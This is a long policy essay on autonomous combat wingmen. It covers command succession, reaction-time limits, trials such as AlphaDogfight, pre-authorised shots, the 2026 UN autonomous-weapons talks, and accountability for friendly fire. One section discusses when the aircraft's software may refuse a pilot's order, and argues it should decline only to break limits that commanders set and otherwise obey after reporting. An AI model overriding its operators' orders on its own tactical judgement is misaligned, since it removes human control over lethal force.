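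People can loosen the limits as they gain experience. Cantwell reports that pilots first asked for as much information and detailed control as possible, then wanted less data once repeated practice had made them more confident. The Air Force wants software that can explain its actions after a flight in language pilots use, which would help crews judge whether an unexpected action was useful or just lucky.

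### How many aircraft one person can direct

The Air Force has not settled how many CCAs one person should direct. Trevithick reports suggestions ranging from three to eight CCAs per piloted fighter, and Penney cites industry studies that put the number at six or seven. How many one person can manage depends heavily on the task. Search says he could handle one aircraft if he had to land it with a joystick, but potentially hundreds if they were patrolling fixed areas.

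Suppose each CCA needs a decision every five minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds. An operator with nothing else to do could direct 15 aircraft, while a fighter pilot who can spare a quarter of their attention could direct three. If combat then requires a decision from each aircraft every minute, the full-time operator can manage three and the pilot cannot keep up with even one. In practice, decisions also arrive in bunches, so planners should leave some spare capacity.

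Search would include how much attention the operator can spare when rating a task. A pilot chasing an enemy at full speed might be able to send a CCA only one instruction every five minutes. A task that needs instructions more often is therefore too hard for that pairing, even if the software could perform it under a ground operator.

Penney describes how flight leads already adjust their orders to their workload. A lead gives an inexperienced wingman exact instructions, such as to make a hard 180-degree turn, but gives a trusted one an objective and leaves the method open. Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* describes CCAs as responding to the second kind of order, which is based on intent. But Penney warns that software most needs exact instructions in confusing situations, when the lead has the least time to give them.

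A better interface can reduce the pilot's workload. The engineers who developed the Sidewinder missile planned to use a voltmeter to show whether it had detected its target. A test pilot objected that he would have to look away from the enemy to read it, so they used a sound instead. Penney makes the same objection to strapping a tablet into the cockpit, as was done for the F-22 pilot who directed the MQ-20 in October 2025. She wants the controls built into the fighter's own displays and switches.

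Cropsey wants the decision to be as simple as using a phone, however complex the system behind it. This is sensible for moving a patrol, but a person approving a shot also needs to see the evidence for a "hostile" label. Penney suggests letting pilots check the data from individual sensors, as well as the combined picture, when they need to, as F-22 and F-35 pilots already can.

### One patrol and three failures

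A patrol might consist of two F-22s and four CCAs. A battle manager in a radar aircraft watches the wider area, and a ground operator launches and recovers the CCAs. Before take-off, the air operations centre could approve an order of succession like this one, which is an illustration and not current doctrine.

| Authority | First holder | Next holders, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Command of the CCAs | Flight lead | Second F-22 pilot, battle manager |
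| Weapon release | Flight lead | Second F-22 pilot, then battle manager, once each has accepted it |
| Control link | Lead's F-22 | Second F-22, radar aircraft, ground station |
| Flight safety | Ground operator, through limits set before take-off | Another ground operator |

In the first failure, the lead orders two CCAs north to cover a gap while the battle manager orders them south to meet approaching bombers. Both orders are genuine. If the software always obeyed the latest message, the CCAs might turn back and forth until they ran low on fuel. If it always obeyed the more senior officer, it might follow someone whose information was several minutes old.

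Collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) should have one commander at a time. If the battle manager's order conflicts with the lead's, the CCAs should keep following the lead, report the conflict to both, and change commander only after a formal transfer. In that transfer, the battle manager requests the aircraft, the lead releases them, and the CCAs confirm the change to both. In an emergency, an officer with authority over both could take the CCAs without the lead's agreement, but the lead must still receive notice of the change.

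Any authorised person on the mission should be able to order an immediate hold-fire, while only the holder of release authority can order a shot. A mistaken order to shoot could kill a friendly crew before anyone could correct it. Holding fire by mistake could also lead to the loss of an aircraft, but the lead could ask for the order to be lifted.

Published doctrine only outlines this rule. Centralised command lets an operations centre override its earlier plan, as in the CSIS example. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force has also said CCAs will work within established command structures. These principles are too general to determine which of two valid messages software should obey.

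In the second failure, jamming cuts the link between the lead and the CCAs. If the second F-22 or the radar aircraft can still reach them, someone aboard can take over. But if that happens too quickly, the lead's link may return and leave the CCAs with two commanders. One solution is to let the lead's authority expire 30 seconds after the CCAs last receive a valid message from the lead. The next person can take command only after that, and the lead needs a new transfer to regain it.

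If nobody can reach the CCAs, they should stop any attack in which they have not yet released a weapon. They might continue searching for a few minutes if the mission order allows it, then fly home by the route that friendly forces expect. An earlier "die" order should lapse when the link is lost, since the pilot can no longer cancel it.

According to Search, traditional aircraft that lose contact with a pilot follow a fixed set of approved actions. Penney recommends a fuller plan for CCAs, based on the "contracts" that piloted formations agree on before flight. If radios fail, for example, a pilot may rock the wings as a signal to rejoin, or everyone may switch to a second plan that relies on precise timing. Her proposal, which comes from a research institute, does not specify who takes command next. The Air Force still has to test operation under interference and without instructions, according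 to Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone*.

In the third failure, an enemy missile destroys the lead's F-22. At first the CCAs may be unable to tell this from a broken link, because the messages stop in both cases, so they should start by following the same 30-second rule. If the pilot of the second F-22 sees the explosion, that pilot can declare the lead lost and take command at once.

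If the lead pilot is killed or missing, command can pass quickly, but authority to release weapons should not pass until the new holder accepts it. The second pilot may be evading a missile and not know which contacts the lead had marked for attack. Until someone accepts the authority, the CCAs should not fire on the basis of the lead's last instruction, but they can keep their distance from other aircraft, track the enemy and jam if their orders permit it.

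The second pilot may also be too busy to direct four aircraft. The battle manager could take command of all four, or the pilot could keep two and hand over the other two. Planners should decide this before the flight, because the question will arise just after the formation has lost half its pilots.

Pilots in a formation normally agree before a flight who will take over if the lead has to leave, and the same practice would suit CCAs. In 2022, Tim Grayson, then a special assistant to the Air Force secretary, told Penney's magazine that command and control might "fall over to a different platform" during a fight. His idea came from studies and included no rule for who takes over or when. Search's account of the three draft manuals doesn't mention succession, though the drafts may cover it. In early 2026, an Air Force panel was still discussing the development of operating concepts and tactics,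 according to AFA's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*.

### May software refuse an order or direct a pilot?

A human wingman who cannot carry out a lead's order can answer "unable" and give a short reason. Penney wants CCAs to be able to do the same. Some refusals are easy to accept. For example, a CCA with too little fuel to reach the northern patrol should report that, and one that receives an unauthenticated order to fire should ignore it and warn its commander.

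The CCA should also decline an order that would break a limit its commanders have set. Anderson notes that NATO's rules of engagement already contain limits that engineers could put into software, such as geographical safe zones, lists of sensitive targets and safe distances. If a pilot under pressure marks a target inside a safe zone, the CCA can refuse to fire and display the boundary, which the pilot may have forgotten.

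The refusal may be wrong because the protected list is out of date or because enemy interference has given the CCA a false position. The aircraft should therefore report which limit it is applying and what data it is using, so that someone can correct the error. Commanders should decide beforehand who can lift each limit. A flight lead might be allowed to let the CCA fly closer to the lead's own aircraft, while only the operations centre could remove a site from the protected list.

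When a disagreement is only about tactics, the software should report the danger and then obey the lead, unless the order crosses a fixed limit. For example, it should go north if the lead orders it to, even if it calculates that a southern route is safer. The lead may know about a friendly aircraft or a rescue that is missing from the software's data. A CCA should never refuse an order to hold fire on the grounds that shooting would be tactically better.

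Software can sometimes tell a pilot what to do without taking command. Penney points out that a wingman who sees an attacker may call "break right, flare", and the lead turns at once. The lead still commands the formation and can overrule the call. A CCA that detects a missile the lead has not noticed should be able to send the same warning.

In July 2002, a collision between two civil aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, showed how dangerous an unclear rule can be. All 71 people aboard were killed. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb. The crew followed the controller, and the other aircraft also descended, as its own system instructed. International rules now require pilots to follow the system when it conflicts with the controller.

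That rule works because the two aircraft's systems coordinate their instructions and have one narrow purpose. If four CCAs each sent the lead pilot separate advice about a missile, they could cause the same confusion as at Überlingen. The lead's aircraft should combine their warnings into one instruction, and crews should practise obeying it. The pilot has more time to judge advice about where to attack, or whether to stay and fight, and should remain free to reject it.

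## When a decision has to be faster than a person can make it

A lead pilot can weigh a CCA's advice only when there is time. A missile closing at 1,000 metres per second arrives in 20 seconds if detected 20 kilometres away, and in 5 seconds if detected 5 kilometres away. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine reportedly expects that such speed may require complete autonomy, but these times support that for only some decisions.

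### Where the seconds go

Before a distant operator's order can reach an aircraft under attack, a sensor must confirm that a detected object is real, a data link must carry the report, and a display must show it. The operator must then recognise what the report means, choose a response and send the order.

Psychologists have good measurements of only the simplest steps in a human decision. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on. W. E. Hick found in 1952 that this time grows by a roughly constant amount, often about 0.15 seconds, each time the number of equally likely options doubles. Going from one option to eight therefore adds less than half a second. But Hick's subjects already knew what each light meant, and working out what a situation means takes far longer.

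The US Federal Aviation Administration has long estimated that a pilot needs 12.5 seconds to see another aircraft and change course. The estimate allows 0.1 seconds to see the aircraft, 1 to recognise it, 5 to realise that it is on a collision course, 4 to decide which way to turn, 0.4 to move the controls and 2 for the pilot's own aircraft to respond. These are planning figures for civil flying, and nobody measured them in combat. The table applies them to a CCA's operator on the ground and uses invented but plausible values where the estimate has no figure.

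| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 1.0 | Invented |
| Transmission to the operator | 0.5 | Invented |
| Display | 0.5 | Invented |
| Recognition | 6.1 | Aviation estimate |
| Choice | 4.0 | Aviation estimate |
| Reply | 0.9 | 0.4 to move a control (aviation estimate), 0.5 to send the order (invented) |
| Total | 13.0 | |

The aircraft takes two more seconds to respond, which brings the total to 15 seconds. If the sensor detects the missile at 20 kilometres, the CCA starts to turn with 5 seconds left, which may be enough. If the sensor detects it at 5 kilometres, the missile hits 10 seconds before the turn would have begun. If the total link delay is five seconds instead of one, the CCA starts to turn with only 1 second left in the 20-kilometre case.

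A rehearsed response to an alarm is faster. The designers of airliners' collision-avoidance equipment assume that a pilot begins to follow its first instruction within five seconds. If the operator responds as quickly, the order reaches the CCA after about seven and a half seconds, which is still too late for a missile detected at 5 kilometres. The order would arrive in time only if the operator pressed a button the moment the alarm sounded. An operator who did that would not have checked anything, and would only have delayed what the software was about to do.

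### The longer wait before the first shot

The decision to open fire beyond visual range usually comes much earlier. Suppose a radar detects an unknown fighter at 150 kilometres, the two aircraft close at 600 metres per second, and the defender wants to shoot at 60 kilometres. The operator has 150 seconds to decide, more than ten times the requirement in the table. A CCA can extend this time by turning across the unknown aircraft's path. If the turn halves the closing speed, the operator has five minutes.

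Several things can leave an operator short of time. An operator who spends ten seconds on each of eight contacts needs 80 seconds to check them all once. A stealthy opponent may not appear on radar until it is 70 kilometres away, which leaves 17 seconds before a shot planned for 60 kilometres. The opponent's missile may also outrange the defender's, which can make 60 kilometres too late. Air combat beyond visual range therefore isn't always slow. An air force can still often gain time for this decision with better sensors, more distance or a different route, but it can do little to lengthen the last five seconds of a missile's flight.

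### What the air-combat trials measured

Software has beaten a skilled pilot in simulation, under rules that suited software. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs from eight teams. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an F-16 pilot in all five of their fights. The pilot, whose call sign was Banger, was a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school and wore a virtual-reality headset.

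The fights were one against one with guns only, and an aircraft scored damage by keeping its nose pointed at the opponent from 500 to 3,000 feet away. The simulator gave the software the exact position and movement of the other aircraft, while Banger had to look for it. The software also gained much of its advantage from head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Reaction speed probably helped, but the trial doesn't show how much, because the software also had perfect information, aimed precisely and flew without regard for the risk of a crash.

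DARPA then moved the contest to real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, AI programs flew the X-62A, the modified F-16 described earlier, on 21 test flights that ended in dogfights against a piloted F-16. The aircraft flew nose to nose and came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, but neither fired a weapon. The X-62A had no radar at the time, so the software received its opponent's position over a data link.

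DARPA never published a score. Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 and described its contest with an experienced pilot as roughly even, far closer than five to nil. Safety pilots aboard could switch the AI off, but DARPA said they never had to during the dogfights. If the 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would close a 2,000-foot gap in little more than a second. A safety pilot could not have recognised and corrected a bad turn in that time, so the limits built into the software and the flight plan must have done much to keep the aircraft apart.

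The Gripen flights of 2025 were closer to how modern fighters are expected to fight. Helsing, a German defence company, installed its Centaur software in a Swedish Saab Gripen E, which flew three times over the Baltic between 28 May and 3 June. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D, which the Gripen E tracked with its own sensors. During that flight, the testers varied the starting distance and speed and cut off information from the ground.

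The Gripen E flights are good evidence that software can maneuver an aircraft in a long-range engagement using real sensor data. However, the aircraft fired no missiles and faced one opponent at a time, and the pilot aboard could take over. Everyone involved knew whose aircraft the opponent was, so nobody had to decide whether an unknown aircraft was an enemy. Saab and Helsing have published no win rate. The CCA flights of 2026 added live missile launches and group tactics, but there are no public figures from them on the quality or speed of a decision to attack.

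Recent simulations include more aircraft but simplify the fight in other ways. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of simulated F-16s and A-4s to fight three against three. A commander program chose whether each aircraft would attack, get behind the enemy, or flee, and a second program worked the controls. Each choice lasted at most 15 control steps, so the commander could revise its tactics much faster than a person.

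The simulated cannon reached 3.5 kilometres, almost four times as far as in AlphaDogfight. At each simulation step, which lasted a hundredth of a second, it had an 80% chance of destroying a target, so an aircraft that strayed into the firing zone was almost certain to be lost within a few steps. The team left out missiles, the weapons a CCA carries, because their range and guidance could make close combat pointless. Training rewarded kills, especially from behind, and penalised crashes, losses and wasted shots. It did not penalise hitting a friendly or neutral aircraft, because every other aircraft came labelled as friend or opponent.

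The same researchers connected such programs to a military simulator that people can join from a mock cockpit. *Towards Human Engagement with Realistic AI Combat Pilots* (Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues, 2025) reports an 80% win rate in ten-against-ten fights. The opponents were programs that chose among the same three behaviours with fixed probabilities, which makes them easy to exploit, and the paper gives no results against people. Its stated aim is to keep such agents supportive, not autonomous, where lives are at stake.

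Together, the trials show that software can manoeuvre at least as well as good pilots in some narrowly defined fights. They provide almost no evidence about whether it can correctly decide whom to shoot, because in every trial someone had decided that before the fight began.

### The argument that speed requires delegation

The case for handing decisions to machines usually runs as follows.

1. Some decisions in air combat must be made within seconds.
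2. People cannot make them that quickly.
3. Losing the fight is unacceptable.
4. Machines must therefore make those decisions.

The table supports the claim about human speed for a missile detected at close range. People cannot judge a new situation in five seconds. But a commander can order before take-off that a CCA shall evade any missile within 10 kilometres, and that decision needs no human reaction time when a missile appears.

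If "losing" means losing one CCA, the air force already accepted that possibility when it bought an attritable aircraft. The claim is much stronger, and so is the case for delegation, if it means losing a pilot, a city's defences or a war. But few individual shots decide a war, so the risk of losing a war doesn't by itself justify a rule for every drone.

The argument also assumes that the machine will decide well enough. A wrong decision in half a second may be worse than no decision. For evasion, the standard is low. Suppose only one missile warning in ten is real. A CCA that evades every time makes nine unnecessary turns, which use up fuel and flares and reduce the formation's cover, and may save itself once. A CCA that shot at the supposed source of each warning would attack nine aircraft or batteries that had not fired at it. Some might be enemies anyway, but others might be friendly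 or neutral, and the attacks could not be undone.

Destroying the attacker also does little to help in the shortest emergencies, because it cannot stop a missile that is already homing by itself. The CCA needs to turn, release decoys, or jam or destroy the missile. The deadline of seconds therefore applies mainly to protective actions, and there is usually more time to decide whether to attack a crewed aircraft.

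Destroying the missile is the hardest case for the present American rule. Suppose a CCA carries small interceptors that pull ahead of it at 500 metres per second and must meet the incoming missile at least a kilometre away. An interceptor takes two seconds to cover that kilometre, and the missile covers two kilometres in the same time, so the CCA must launch by the time the missile is 3 kilometres away. If the sensor detects the missile at 5 kilometres, the operator has two seconds to decide, which is too little time for a considered choice. Yet an interceptor is a weapon, so the Air Force's promise on weapon release, as written, would forbid the CCA from launching it automatically, even though this is the easiest kind of automatic shot to justify, because the target is a machine that is about to hit something.

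A supporter of wider delegation can reply that the first side to shoot often wins, even at long range. Suppose two equal fighters approach each other and one fires at 60 kilometres. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and the target keeps approaching at 300, the missile arrives after 46 seconds. A defender who takes ten seconds longer to decide can still fire back well before then. But the side that fired first can also turn away first, and the defender has to choose between guiding a missile and escaping one. This handicap is a good reason to give operators better displays and earlier warning, and perhaps to let them authorise an attack on an identified enemy formation in advance, but a weaker reason to let software decide which formations are enemies.

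### Approval, veto and permission in advance

Three common arrangements combine a person's judgement with a machine's speed. The operator can approve every shot. The software can announce a shot and fire unless the operator stops it within a set time, called the veto period. Or the commander can pre-authorise shots, which the software fires without further approval.

Requiring an operator's approval for each shot and giving the operator a veto lead to the same result if the operator decides in time, but they differ if the operator does nothing. Suppose software proposes 100 shots, five of them at the wrong aircraft, and the operator is too busy to respond to any. With a veto, the software fires all 100, including the five. If the shots need approval, it fires none, and 95 enemies get away or fire first. A commander choosing between the two has to decide which failure would be worse, and the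 answer may differ between a peacetime patrol and a mass missile attack on a city.

A veto is nominal if the operator cannot realistically use it. Excluding the second for sensing, the table allows 12 seconds for a report to reach the operator and for the operator to understand it, decide and send an answer. A five-second veto period therefore only delays the shot while a person watches. Even a 15-second period is too short if four CCAs announce shots at once, because the operator then has less than four seconds for each.

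More time does not help an operator who has no way to check the system's information. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, but no second source of information. Jamming can also defeat a veto by blocking the operator's "no". Designers can prevent this by making the software treat a broken link as a refusal, but the weapon is then useless wherever the enemy can jam the link.

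Approval can become nominal too, if a tired operator gets used to approving every request. To test for this, Khachatryan, in the Lieber Institute essay, proposes trials in which the system is set to misclassify a target to see whether the operator notices. He also proposes guarantees of how long an override takes to reach the aircraft under jamming. If operators catch nine in ten planted errors, their approval or veto is a useful check, but if they catch only one in ten, the air force should describe the weapon as one that chooses its own targets, even if an operator can approve or veto each attack.

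Pre-authorisation gives people hours instead of seconds to decide, but they have to decide about aircraft they have not yet seen. The longer the permission lasts, the more likely the situation is to change. If there is a 0.1% chance each minute that a friendly aircraft strays unannounced into the area, the chance is 2% over 20 minutes and 11% over two hours. A careful permission would therefore specify a small area, a short time and a maximum number of shots, require positive evidence that the target is hostile, and lapse if any of these conditions can no longer be checked.

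How much commanders should authorise in advance depends on what a mistake would destroy. They can pre-authorise turns and decoys broadly, and jamming within limits, because the damage from an error is usually small. Pre-authorising the interception of missiles is defensible if the sensors can reliably tell a missile from an aircraft, which Patriot's software twice failed to do in 2003. The rule should remain that a person approves every shot at anything that may have a crew, and there will often be enough time to do this before a long-range shot.

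### Faster mistakes

Faster firing leaves people less time to notice errors. If a machine had been allowed to fire as soon as the Tornado was labelled hostile, Patriot's software would have had even less time to correct its mistake than the crew gave it. A classification error shared by ten CCAs with four missiles each could also lead them to fire all 40 within seconds. If one operator spent 13 seconds on each shot, firing all 40 would take almost nine minutes, and someone might see the first missile hit a friendly aircraft before the second was launched.

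A different danger with reliable machines is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation even against one's own instinct. Khachatryan warns of this bias and expects it to grow as the machines succeed. A pilot whose autonomous wingman has just drawn off two missiles will be inclined to believe its next target report. But surviving missiles is weak evidence that the aircraft identifies targets well, and the sensors behind the report may have been jammed or deceived since the last one.

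The third worry is that automated responses on opposing sides could escalate into a fight. Suppose one country's drones answer any radar lock with a lock of their own, and another country's drones treat a returned lock as a sign of hostile intent and shoot. Each rule may seem reasonable to the people who wrote it. But if each aircraft reacts in half a second, two patrols meeting near a border could go from a routine radar check to a missile launch in about a second. By contrast, the Black Sea encounter of 2023 lasted at least half an hour, and both governments had time to choose a diplomatic response.

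There is no public case of two autonomous aircraft starting a battle in this way, so its likelihood is a matter of judgement. A fairly easy remedy in peacetime is to let software react instantly with non-lethal actions, such as turning away, while a person decides whether to fire. This is harder to sustain in a war against an opponent who fires automatically. Even then, an air force can let its machines shoot down missiles automatically without letting them fire automatically on crewed aircraft.

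### Using the machine to give the pilot more time

Autonomous wingmen may also give pilots more time to decide. If a CCA flies 30 kilometres ahead of its lead and the enemy approaches at 600 metres per second, the CCA's sensors can give the pilot 50 seconds more warning than the fighter's own. If the CCA also draws the first missiles, as Khachatryan suggests, the pilot can spend more of that time checking the target.

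Those extra seconds have legal consequences. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty on the protection of civilians in war, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, to choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military manual contains similar duties. The word "feasible" is important because the law judges a pilot by the information reasonably available at the time, and a pilot dodging a missile with one blurred radar track can check very little.

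If the wingman supplies a second sensor and another 50 seconds, more checking becomes feasible, so the pilot has to do it. Khachatryan calls this an accountability paradox and would extend the duty to supervising the machine. A pilot who ignored a warning about a degraded sensor could then be at fault for relying on it.

The argument reverses the usual case for speed. It is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on the pilot actually getting the time. If two CCAs each need a 20-second decision from the pilot while the enemy approaches, those decisions take up 40 of the 50 seconds. Any legal judgment should then rest on what the pilot could do in the remaining ten seconds, not on advertised performance. The trials Khachatryan wants would include jamming, decoys and civilian traffic, and pilots would have to verify targets and abort attacks while they supervised the drones.

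The detailed duties in Article 57 mainly protect civilians on the ground. For fighting in the air, a separate paragraph requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which would include checking that a radar track is not an airliner. The article does not protect enemy fighter pilots. It was also not written to prevent friendly fire, so commanders have to add checks for that through the rules of engagement.

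Software updates complicate the duty further. States that have joined the protocol must review the legality of new weapons, and reviewers usually assume that a weapon's behaviour will stay the same. Khachatryan wants a new review when new training data, a major update or unexpected behaviour in service changes what the wingman may do. An air force that updates its CCAs overnight would need a quick way to tell a minor repair from a change that affects how the aircraft find targets.

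### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Since 2014, governments have argued about how much human control to require over autonomous weapons, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or harm civilians and fighters indiscriminately. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. By the end of 2026 they had agreed on a non-binding text and two more years of work, but not on a treaty about autonomous weapons.

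A group of government experts finished the text on the night of 4 September after three years. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks are lawful, and lists ways to reduce risk. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text in the last days. The final version dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether their behaviour is predictable, reliable and explainable.

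The chair's explanation of the text bears directly on pre-authorisation. According to an automatic, unofficial United Nations transcript of the final session, he said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its designers intended. A weapon fits if people name only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, but not if it engages a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified.

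A flight lead who marks four radar tracks and lets a CCA time its shots at them would therefore not be using an autonomous weapon under the description, as long as the CCA could do no more than that. A commander who lets the CCA attack any aircraft of a certain type in a block of airspace for 20 minutes would be using one. Because the description emphasizes capability, it is hard to classify a CCA whose software could choose targets but whose weapon lock opens only on an operator's order. An official might count the lock as a limit on what the system can do, or as a restriction that the next update could remove.

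Turkey, whose Kızılelma has already shot down a target drone, put its reading of the text on record in the same session. It said the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation", and does not require constant direct human control. Turkey did not specify whether self-protection includes firing a weapon. Other states may not have accepted this reading, but under it a government could commit to human control and still pre-authorise a drone to defend itself.

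States disagree mainly over whether new binding law is needed. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law is enough, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Britain and China welcomed the September text and wanted the work to continue by consensus within the convention. Austria argued that another round of discussion would settle nothing and called for negotiations on a protocol.

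The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with limits on the rest. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it warns that users will probably not know who or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where. A short, narrow pre-authorisation reduces that uncertainty without removing it. Like the Pentagon's term "materiel targets", the proposed ban raises the question of whether a missile fired at a crewed fighter targets a person.

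Campaigners asked for a one-year deadline. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some systems and regulate others. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 163 states voted at the UN General Assembly in October for a resolution calling for negotiations, and only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

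A majority of that size cannot open negotiations by itself in Geneva. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations at the convention's review conference in November but failed. Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that around 100 nations backed the move and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. Early on 21 November, the conference settled on a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument within two years.

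The experts may recommend that the instrument become a binding protocol, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the path to one was "still open", according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The US Air Force plans to choose its main supplier of CCA mission software more than a year before the experts' deadline.

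## Who answers for a wrong shot

Any new international rules on autonomous weapons are probably years away. Until then, existing law and military discipline will determine who answers if a CCA's missile kills the wrong person. Suppose a CCA's software labels a distant contact hostile, the flight lead approves the shot, and the missile kills the pilot of a friendly F-16.

"Responsible" has several meanings in such a case. Everyone whose actions made a difference has causal responsibility, including a mechanic who missed a loose wire in the F-16's transponder. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have foreseen the harm and had a real chance to prevent it. For criminal responsibility, a prosecutor must prove a defined offence, usually including a state of mind such as intent or recklessness. Command responsibility, in its everyday military sense, is an officer's duty to answer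 for their orders and for how their unit carries them out. A government has state responsibility for what its armed forces do, even if no individual did anything wrong.

### What five people knew

The table adds invented details to the case. The F-16 is low on fuel and taking a shortcut home, and its transponder has failed. The lead is also watching two other contacts, and approves the shot six seconds after the request appears.

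| Person | Knew | Did not know | Could have prevented the death by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lead | The display showed "hostile, 97%" and no IFF reply | The software often mislabels F-16s seen from the front | Waiting, or calling the battle manager |
| Battle manager | An F-16 had left its planned route | The lead was about to shoot | Warning nearby formations |
| Commander who set the rules | The software's average error rate | The rate for F-16s seen from the front was far worse | Requiring a second sensor before any shot |
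| Testers | The software mislabelled 3% of F-16s seen from the front | Pilots would shoot on the label alone | Putting that figure at the front of their report |
| Developer | The latest update caught more enemies but raised more false alarms | Which friendly aircraft would be in the area | Checking the update against each friendly type |

The lead made the final decision but was poorly placed to see the mistake. The testers had learned the crucial fact weeks earlier but could not act on it, and the commander, who could have, did not know it. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of people and drone swarms, calls this an active responsibility gap, meaning that no human is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm.

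On these facts, the testers deserve some blame for burying the figure, and the commander for not asking how the error rate varied between aircraft types. If the commander had read the figure and ignored it, the commander would deserve most of the blame. If the display had warned the lead that the label was unreliable from that angle, she would deserve much more blame.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a familiar rule for simpler machines, under which the operator answers when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer may answer when it does not. The rule works badly for software that classifies aircraft, because the software's specification allows some errors. If the contract permits one false alarm in 1,000 and the wrong shot came from that one, the software worked as specified, and the rule would blame the lead for an error she could not see.

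### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, two American F-16s were flying home over Afghanistan when their pilots saw gunfire near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers training at the Tarnak Farm range, and their weapons could not threaten aircraft at the F-16s' altitude. *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident* (Kozaryn, 2002) gives the sequence of radio calls. The wingman, Major Harry Schmidt, asked a radar aircraft for permission to fire his cannon. The controller told him to stand by, then asked for more information and told him to hold fire. Schmidt supplied the information, declared self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four soldiers and injured eight.

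A board led jointly by an American and a Canadian general blamed the two pilots' lack of flight discipline. It found that failings in their immediate command had contributed to the bombing but had not caused it. A separate Canadian board, the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry, also placed the "proximate fault" with the pilots in its *Final Report*. The Canadian board thought that a longer look from a safe height and distance should have shown them that the gunfire was no direct threat.

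The Canadian board also found serious failures on the ground. The squadron's planners had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack, and neither the F-16 pilots nor the radar aircraft's crew knew about the range. The Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry added that Schmidt had not marked the gunfire's position properly, so he could not report its coordinates. If the controllers had received the coordinates, they might have matched the gunfire to the exercise.

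CBC News' *Friendly fire case* (2005) reports that the US Air Force at first charged Schmidt with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and eight of assault, and charged his flight lead, Major William Umbach, with aiding and abetting. Schmidt faced up to 64 years in prison on the manslaughter charges, but neither man stood trial. In June 2003 Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and supported his request to retire, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won't court-martial F-16 pilots*. Carlson offered Schmidt non-judicial punishment, in which a commander decides the case instead of a court.

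Schmidt refused, so Carlson sent a charge of dereliction of duty to a court-martial. A year later Schmidt asked for the non-judicial process. In July 2004 Carlson found him guilty, reprimanded him and took $5,672 of his pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004). Schmidt could stay in the Air National Guard but no longer fly Air Force aircraft. Carlson concluded that Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext to attack, after Umbach had warned him to make sure the people below were not "friendlies".

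Schmidt blamed the "fog of war" and said his superiors had never told him about the exercise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Guilty in Soldiers' Deaths in Afghanistan*. The Canadian board agreed that he did not know about it. That is a good reason to criticise the planners, but it is a weak excuse for Schmidt, who could have obeyed an order to hold fire without knowing about the exercise.

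Klein asked who would have been accountable if an autonomous aircraft had attacked the same soldiers. He suggested the programmers who wrote the faulty identification software, the squadron's commanding officer, the senior commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them, but did not choose between these possibilities.

The inquiries' findings suggest that if an autonomous aircraft had received the order to hold fire and bombed anyway, investigators would have looked for a fault in its design, testing or radio. If nobody had loaded the range into its mission data, the planning failure could have become the main cause instead of a contributing one. Several people might each have been partly responsible, though perhaps none as clearly as a pilot who disregarded an order.

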